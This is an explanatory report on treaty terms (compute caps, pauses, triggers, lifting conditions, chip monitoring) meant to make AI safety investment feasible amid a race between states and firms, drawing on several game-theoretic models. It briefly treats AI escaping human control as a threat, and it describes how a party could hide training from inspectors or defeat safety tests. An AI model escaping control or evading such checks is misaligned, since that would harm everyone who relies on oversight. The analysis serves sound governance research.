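# International agreement terms that could make AI safety investment feasible during a development race

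## Why a race discourages spending on safety

In an AI development race, rival projects, run by companies or states, each gain from reaching advanced AI before the others. Racing tends to discourage safety investment, meaning the time, computing power, money and staff that a project devotes to making AI less likely to cause catastrophe rather than more capable. An international agreement between projects, or between their governments, might relieve some of this pressure. It could limit how fast anyone advances, allow inspections, set a minimum level of safety investment, share research and profits, reward compliance, or punish cheating. No study has settled which of these terms would do the most good, and the answer depends largely on why rivals underinvest in safety.

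### The racers and the price of caution

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the best-known AI projects, and governments back them. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. They note that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep key technology from competitors, and that China and the European Union have taken similar measures. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that opponents of a pause point in particular to an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba. He presented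 a roadmap towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

It is less clear whether the Chinese state is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no obvious public sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and not yet the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has loosened its chip export controls more than once, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government does in secret, and President Trump's own slogan is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The doubt matters to treaty drafters because a country that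 is not racing may start once it believes that its rival is.

A careful project gives up mostly speed. Computing power used for safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time, and researchers studying how to control AI systems are not making them more capable. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, since checks and staged releases slow progress. A bigger budget does not remove all of this delay. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, bases its case on the point that safety progress takes time. At each stage, a developer needs to make sure the next generation of systems will not be catastrophic, and if capabilities arrive before that work is complete, money spent on it may come too late.

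Nobody knows how much it will cost to make an AI system safe. In a 2018 research agenda on AI governance, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the range of opinion. Optimists think a modest effort will be enough, perhaps 1 to 10% of the cost of developing the system. A middle group estimates 10 to 100%, and pessimists estimate more than 100%. The leading project could probably spend an extra 1 to 10% and stay ahead. If safety cost more than the system itself, the leader's total costs would more than double while a less careful competitor caught up.

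A project that invests in safety bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit. If a company delays a release by three months to make it safer, it alone loses that time, and its competitors gain ground. The lower risk of catastrophe protects those competitors and everyone else just as much. A project that hurries keeps the gain in position for itself, while a disaster would harm all of them. Rendall and colleagues add that unsafe development is faster and easier than safe development, and that a race takes time and resources away from safety research and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on it.

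Researchers were treating AI races as an arms-control problem well before the current boom. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong presented a conference paper in 2009 called "Arms control and intelligence explosions" (an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement). Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, argued that hostility between states would encourage risk-taking, and listed better treaties and better verification among the things that might help. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Section 6.4 of Dafoe's later agenda covers avoiding or ending a race. He conjectured that states would cooperate more readily where compliance is easy to verify and where a breakout, a secret advance by one party while the other keeps to the agreement, takes a long time. He thought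 AI looked unpromising on both counts, but that technical work might improve matters.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so raising its safety level lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, the catastrophe probability. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other team builds an AI.

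A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse it judges a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

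Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). If both take full precautions, the leader wins. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than D below the leader's. Suppose the leader has chosen s. The follower's least reckless way to win is then to go a hair under s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, or (1 − e)s in all. So the follower undercuts when

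s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

D/e is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without the follower gaining by undercutting it. Choosing a lower level would add risk for no benefit. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's level is the smaller of 1 and D/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain it in a sentence instead of with algebra.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The leader cannot be more careful without giving the follower an incentive to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, for example, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.3, against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for standing aside. When the leader chooses 0.25, both options give the follower 0.05, so it has no reason to overtake. In this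 model a team without rivals gains nothing from risk, so the leader would have taken full precautions if it were alone. The whole 75% risk therefore comes from the presence of a follower that loses the race.

A larger lead or lower enmity increases the leader's safety. With enmity still at 0.8, a lead of 0.8 is enough for full safety. With the lead unchanged, halving enmity to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. The average gain from lower enmity across all possible leads has to be calculated separately.

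More teams usually make things worse, because they leave the leader with a closer second. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit, µ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1), and as long as µ is smaller than e the average catastrophe probability is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

With µ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, that comes to 75% for two teams and 87.5% for five. Extra teams also add danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is otherwise the safest of the paper's three information settings. However, if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams neglect safety and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors. A large µ also means that capability decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions, whereas with µ close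 to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions at all.

In the worked case, if both teams promised full safety and kept the promise, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2, so both should want to sign an agreement. But a follower that secretly dropped its safety to just below 0.8 would win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.8, almost four times what it gets by complying. In this model, a safety agreement therefore has to keep the follower from cheating, while the leader has no reason to cheat because it wins if both teams comply.

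The model is very simple. It assumes that capabilities are fixed, that everyone chooses once, and that a party can make its project completely safe by giving up a known amount, which is not true of any real project. The assumption that matters most for treaties is that a disaster has a payoff of 0, no worse than watching a thoroughly hated rival succeed. If a disaster instead counts as −3, three times as bad as winning is good, the follower's payoff from cheating in the worked case falls to 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2, exactly what it gets by complying. The follower then gains nothing by cheating, and the leader can take full precautions without any agreement. Most of the later argument is about how bad the parties think a disaster would be compared with losing.

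### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and it races only if it expects the other to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026, illustrates the first with the building of nuclear weapons: arming costs 1, and a side that arms alone can take 2 from its opponent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, supply figures for the second, which they think describes a race to superintelligence. One side's payoffs look like this:

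| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma (nuclear arming) | Trust dilemma (superintelligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 10 |
| This side races, the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | −1 | 1 |
| This side holds back, the other races | −2 | 0 |

(The table in Katzke and Futerman has the two lopsided outcomes the wrong way round, but their text leaves no doubt about which they mean.)

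This difference determines what a treaty has to do. In the nuclear column, a state that knows its rival has stayed unarmed gets 1 by arming and 0 by refraining, so it arms. A treaty must change those payoffs through enforcement, which requires somebody able to deliver penalties or rewards. In the superintelligence column, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, so the treaty's main function is assurance, which means giving each side good grounds to believe that the other is complying.

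Those grounds need not be perfect. With the figures in the table, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects a payoff of 10q if it holds back too, and 2q + (1 − q) if it races. It should therefore hold back if q is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 1/2. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that the worse a race is compared with restraint, the less reliable verification has to be. The 10 is their illustrative figure, though, and nobody has measured it.

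Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If those premises hold, a rival has a motive to attack the project before it finishes. If the builder loses control of a system that can defeat every army on earth, the system threatens the builder's own existence. If the builder keeps control, the few people running the system would have enough power to overturn a democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that recognizes these dangers would rather nobody build superintelligence than build it alone.

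Fear of catastrophe does not stop a race by itself. In one example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system it is about to build, and that there is a 20% chance China will succeed in building one if the United States refrains. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. On this reckoning, an agreement has to bring the 20% below 10%, but it does not have to persuade Washington that China is harmless or that AI is more dangerous than it thought.

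The blog post calculates when one game turns into the other. If the outcome in which nobody builds is worth zero, winning is worth W and disaster is worth −K, then a side that builds alone, with catastrophe probability p, expects (1 − p)W − pK. This is worse than mutual restraint when p is greater than W/(W + K). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect this calculation, because the rival is not building. It does affect how much assurance a state will want before it stops, since a state that dreads losing more will want more assurance. One reader objected in the comments that an individual leader might value winning very highly, as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely. That would raise W and therefore the threshold.

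Roussel and colleagues, writing in May 2026, are more guarded. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, against a safe win worth 1, and let it exceed anything at stake between the rivals. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and fairly low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), their formulas imply that each state races whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

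The result changes if one state has a lead. With C at 2, the other settings unchanged, and a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the rival can make up by racing, the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from a catastrophe of its own making. The follower still races. Roussel and colleagues call this world "subversion". Assurance doesn't help here, because the follower races even when it knows the leader has paused. As in the 2013 model, a treaty would have to make complying better for the follower than racing. Fear of catastrophe can therefore create an enforcement problem when one state leads, rather than the trust dilemma it creates between equals.

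They think the room for a moratorium on superintelligence currently looks limited but is growing, because states act on the risk they perceive and perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, several expert statements, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This is weak evidence for how heads of government weigh catastrophe against losing the race. Some later events point the other way. Rendall and colleagues describe a Trump administration that cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation.

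Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, make the fullest case that the race may be a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the game is a coordination game with the same structure as a trust dilemma. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and the slower country has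 a 30% chance of being first, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the game is a coordination game only if both governments put the loss from the shared danger above 12.

Despite the report's title, its algebra allows both games. Root (2026) concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues still expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries build ways of coordinating on a common understanding of the risks. They also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly and AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier in that version when the baseline pace brings larger benefits before AGI arrives and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round. An agreement could therefore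 hold while AGI seems distant and fail as it gets closer.

Some history supports the pessimists. Tomasik quotes a 1986 finding by Ted Greenwood that no arms agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. A Cold War slogan, "Better dead than Red", suggests that some officials may consider defeat as bad as catastrophe, or worse. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that leaders who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The trust-dilemma argument fails for such leaders because it depends on them fearing disaster more than they want to win.

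The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Katzke and Futerman, like the blog post, compare building superintelligence with not building it, so a state that cheats takes on the whole danger of the technology. Abraham and colleagues compare building AGI quickly with building it at an ordinary pace, so cheating adds only the extra danger of haste. Most decisions about safety investment are of the second kind. A project that cuts its testing budget by a third gains a little speed for a little more risk, and its managers can easily convince themselves that this is worthwhile. The case for relying on assurance is therefore strongest for an agreement not to build superintelligence. A treaty that lets the race continue but calls for more safety will probably also need some enforcement.

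## Agreed limits on how fast capabilities advance

Being careful mainly slows a project down, so the most direct remedy is an agreement that limits how fast anyone may advance. If all projects agree not to start training the next generation of models before a certain date, a company that finishes its safety tests by then loses nothing. Its rivals also gain less by skipping their tests, because finishing early only means waiting longer.

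A limit frees computing power as well as time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a project that divides its chips between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. An agreement that stops capability research therefore frees half the chips, and the researchers who were using them, for other work. However, a limit alone doesn't require the project to use them for safety. The project could instead serve more customers or prepare for the end of the limit.

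### What the draft treaties would limit

A pause stops capability work for a time. A cap allows work up to a ceiling, which treaty drafters usually express as an amount of computation. A trigger allows work until tests reveal a danger, and an agreed pace slows everyone's work without stopping it. Treaty drafts often combine these limits.

The usual unit for these limits is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a chip. Systems that take more computation to train tend to be more capable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that computation is also easier to police than ideas, because it needs chips that governments can detect, count and withhold.

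Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under Article II, states must prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need.

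The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, proposes a similar cap in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the further training of a model after the main run, above 10^23 FLOP. Governments must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with all the training code, to a new International Superintelligence Agency. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The agency can monitor a reported run and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, so the draft also includes a trigger that applies below the cap.

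These caps are low. The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules to models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and an executive order by President Biden required reports on models starting at 10^26. The largest models passed 10^24 several years ago, so either treaty would lower the maximum training compute instead of holding it at its current level.

Even so, a cap alone would not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the systems below it, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less and less computation, and proposes that the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The MIRI draft is stricter, and its Article VIII restricts research that would make AI training more effective or efficient. In an emergency, the head of the agency can change a threshold immediately,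 but after thirty days the change needs the approval of a 15-member council.

Both drafts could hinder the safety work they make room for. Miotti's Article II would bar ordinary safety researchers from possessing or using the most capable existing models and leave research on controlling such systems to a future international agency. The MIRI draft counts any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so a company retraining an old model to behave more safely would face the 10^23 limit. The draft lets the agency's council grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, but only by a two-thirds majority. Neither draft requires the projects to spend the time they gain on safety research, and MIRI's makes states' contributions to such research voluntary.

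Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty whose limit depends on evidence of danger. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computation threshold and revise it as knowledge improves. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure its development paused.

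A pause triggered by failed safety tests gives a project a direct reason to invest in safety, because it can go ahead only if its model passes. It also gives the project a reason to hide warning signs. The tests are still weak, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's results considerably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A trigger will also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

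None of these three drafts sets a pace for capability advances. A cap that rises in agreed steps would in effect set one, and Finke envisages gradual increases of this kind.

### When rivals would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the safety level, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

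Suppose the two firms are equally capable and exactly on the safety line. They can pace, advancing at speed g and staying safe, or race at speed 1. If both race, each advances faster by 1 − g. Each unit of capability that they both gain raises their profits at the net rate α − β, so racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of profits. The firms have to weigh this gain against the risk of disaster, which rises as they race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as the single constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value.

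In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so racing together adds 0.5 to the growth of profits. If the danger is below 0.5, the firms race, and no equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state of the race keeps them pacing permanently. They would not want an agreement to pace, because both earn more by racing together. In this model, the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, so at some levels of danger a government should want a limit even though the firms see no need for one. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took account of wider losses.

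When the danger is above 0.5, pacing together is more profitable than racing together, but a firm's best choice still depends on what its rival does. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the safety line loses ground worth (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, without getting a slower rival in return. When the danger is between 0.5 and 1, racing is therefore the best reply to a rival that always races, but two firms that expect each other to pace can both do so, which makes both outcomes equilibria.

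At a danger of 0.9, for instance, a leader that is slightly ahead gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit if it races immediately. If it paces until a rival that never slows down has caught up, and then races, it gets 0.3396. That is only about 1.5% less, but the difference is enough to keep the race going.

Above 1, pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing by both firms no longer is. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not, because the safer interval is worth more than the part of its lead that it loses.

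An agreement would help these firms most in the middle range, which resembles the trust dilemma between states. As long as the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing with the threat that both will race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, because each party prefers to keep it given how the other would respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

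An agreement is easier to reach early, while capability is only slightly ahead of safety. Once capability is far ahead, even evenly matched firms will race, because they would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up. Waiting would also be dangerous, since in this model existing systems remain unsafe until safety catches up with them. An agreement is harder to sustain if firms can hide their unreleased models from each other.

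The model's main weakness on the question of safety investment is that safety advances at speed g whatever the firms do. They can't speed it up by spending money, and they don't slow it down by moving researchers to capability work. Faster safety progress does favour pacing. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the danger constant above the line, the two cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that kept to the safety line would give up only a tenth of its top speed. The model therefore suggests that safety research makes pacing easier, but it gives no evidence that pacing leads anyone to do safety research. Both firms benefit equally when the line moves, so if they had to fund its progress, each might leave the other to do so. If neither did, the line would stop moving and the agreed pace would become an indefinite pause.

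### How much a pause could buy

In Gan's model, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's, safety knowledge grows faster when a project devotes more computing power to it. The simulation covers a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and computing power doubles every six months. Some of the danger comes from having a system in use and accumulates month by month. The rest comes from training each stronger system.

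Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger. A year of safety research at the usual 5% of computing power cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Extra effort brings diminishing returns. If a project moves its whole capability share into safety, raising safety research from 5% to 55% of its computing power, Gan's formula implies that it gains safety knowledge only about 2.2 times as fast.

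The follower starts six months behind and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. About four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, fewer of these ideas are left to spread as the follower catches up, so the follower takes 12 months to close the gap instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for a year without being overtaken, although it has no lead left by the end.

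Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions about how the danger ends. Either the first project to complete its takeoff ends the danger from both, for example through a defensive intervention, or each project remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff. In a separate version, the takeoff lasts twice as long.

| What the projects do | First arrival ends the danger | Both projects run to completion | 36-month takeoff, first arrival ends the danger |
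|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| The leader alone pauses for about 12 months | 29% | 94% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% | 26% |

If both projects pause for only 12 months, the probability is 27% when the first arrival ends the danger, barely better than the 29% that the leader achieves alone. On these figures, an agreement adds little in the first year, but it is valuable because it allows a longer pause than the leader could risk by itself. In the same case, a mutual pause of 36 months lowers the probability to 2.3%, and one of 48 months lowers it to 1.5%.

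The gap between 7% and 79% for the same 24-month pause shows how much depends on what happens after the restart. In the 79% case, the leader finishes safely more often than not, but the follower also continues to the end, with less safety knowledge. A pause of any length leaves open whether the first successful project could protect everyone from the second, and whether the second would let it. An agreement that covers only the pause therefore doesn't remove the danger from the second project.

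Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe for a single project at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. If the chance is 25% instead, a race between two projects has a 28% chance of catastrophe, so a pause could reduce the risk by far less. The figures for mutual pauses also assume that both sides comply, but chip stocks would grow during a pause, making a breakout faster the longer the pause lasted.

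Gan also sets in advance how much of the freed computing power goes to safety research. In the pauses described above, all the computing power that had been used for capabilities goes to safety research. The results show what a pause could achieve if projects used it this way, but like Fudenberg and Koh's results, they do not show that any project would choose to do so.

### Plan A, the open letter and Amodei's proposals

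The AI Futures Project has also published a detailed proposed agreement called Plan A. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited facilities, and research becomes transparent.

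Five years is longer than any pause for which Gan gives a catastrophe probability. Gan's mutual pauses freeze the leader at the beginning of the takeoff, whereas Plan A would freeze systems close to its end. Those systems are more dangerous to keep in use, so the percentages in the table do not apply to Plan A. But safety researchers would have more capable systems to study, and perhaps to help them.

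Others have asked for less than a pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Such tools do not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

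*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

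Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A supporter of Plan A could answer the first reason by saying that China would be a party to the pause. The third reason matters most. If companies can build AI safely at a moderately slower speed, pacing gives up fewer benefits than a pause, but if nobody yet knows how to build it safely, slowing down may only postpone disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic view more than he argues for it.

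Anthropic has also chosen on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter on the post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the company is using at least some of the delay for safety work, as supporters of a limit hope.

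The delay does much less for the world as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Anthropic gives up at least 42 days of pretraining. The delay was meant to make Anthropic's next model safer, which the forecast does not measure. But the forecast does show why a company has little reason to slow down alone just to give everyone more time. Amodei's own figures suggest the same. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, far less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of everyone.

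### When a limit should lift

A limit needs conditions for lifting it because states will hesitate to give up the benefits of AI indefinitely. In Miotti's draft, the international agency may lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would count as compelling.

Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end an agreement once its goal is met. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them specifies an achievement that would end the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal is met. START, for example, had a 15-year term and let a party withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary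 events endangered its supreme interests.

Finke grades several conditions for relaxing a cap on training computation. The most important criterion is accuracy, followed by respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the danger has fallen. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it scores low on accuracy because the date can arrive whether or not anyone has made AI safer. It also gives developers an incentive to spend the last months of the agreement preparing to speed up, and a rival that spent those months on safety would start at a disadvantage.

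Finke considers a condition based on progress in safety and in society's readiness the most accurate, but it is harder to verify. A council of experts could judge whether the condition has been met, although governments may disagree with its verdict or resent its power. A technical test is another option, but a system can pass one test and fail the next. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

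This kind of condition rewards safety research, because the research gets the limit lifted. However, the limit lifts for every project at once, including those that contributed nothing, so each project may still prefer to leave the work to others.

Finke's own recommendation is to apply the cap for five years and leave the difficult part, setting the conditions for relaxing it, to a new organisation during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. The notice period is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement suddenly catches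 up.

The parties could therefore reach the end of the term with no agreed conditions and little new safety knowledge. A restart would be faster than the original race because chips keep accumulating during a pause. In Gan's model, a project's research capacity doubles in a year, so after a 12-month pause it can resume at twice its previous speed. Gan also simulates a leader that pauses alone for 12 months, gives all its computing power to customers and does no dedicated safety research. The probability of catastrophe is then 71%, compared with 80% if both projects race without a pause and 29% if the leader uses the freed computing power for safety.

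## Monitoring and the time left to answer cheating

If a rival secretly continues capability research during an agreed pause, a project that spends the pause on safety work falls behind without knowing it. The project can take that risk only if it would discover such a breakout, and restart its own capability work, before the breakout became decisive. The response window is the time it has to do both.

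Suppose a follower needs twelve months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. If inspectors detect the work after eight months and the leader takes two more to restart, the leader is still ahead. If they detect it after eleven, the follower catches up before the leader can restart. Monitoring gives the leader time to react, though it doesn't slow the follower down. A follower that expects a reaction has less reason to cheat.

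### What inspectors can check in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide monitoring into watching the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are feasible. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

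Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that many H100s could reach the cap of 10^24 operations in the Miotti and MIRI drafts in about three days. A site too small for satellites to detect reliably could therefore break either treaty within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first check to fail.

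In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so they have less need for a single large building.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records every job its chips run. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to check the recorded results, and calculate how many chip-hours all the recorded jobs would have taken. The data centre passes if the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. Sensors on the power supply or the network could help to show that nobody has left jobs out of the record. Inspectors could also restrict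 the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but not enough for the groups to train a large model together.

Research on such sensors is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea with measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including cases in which training was hidden among declared customer work. A treaty would have to cover many thousands of chips, run by people trying to defeat the sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre's AI clusters and the outside world, but the design is still schematic.

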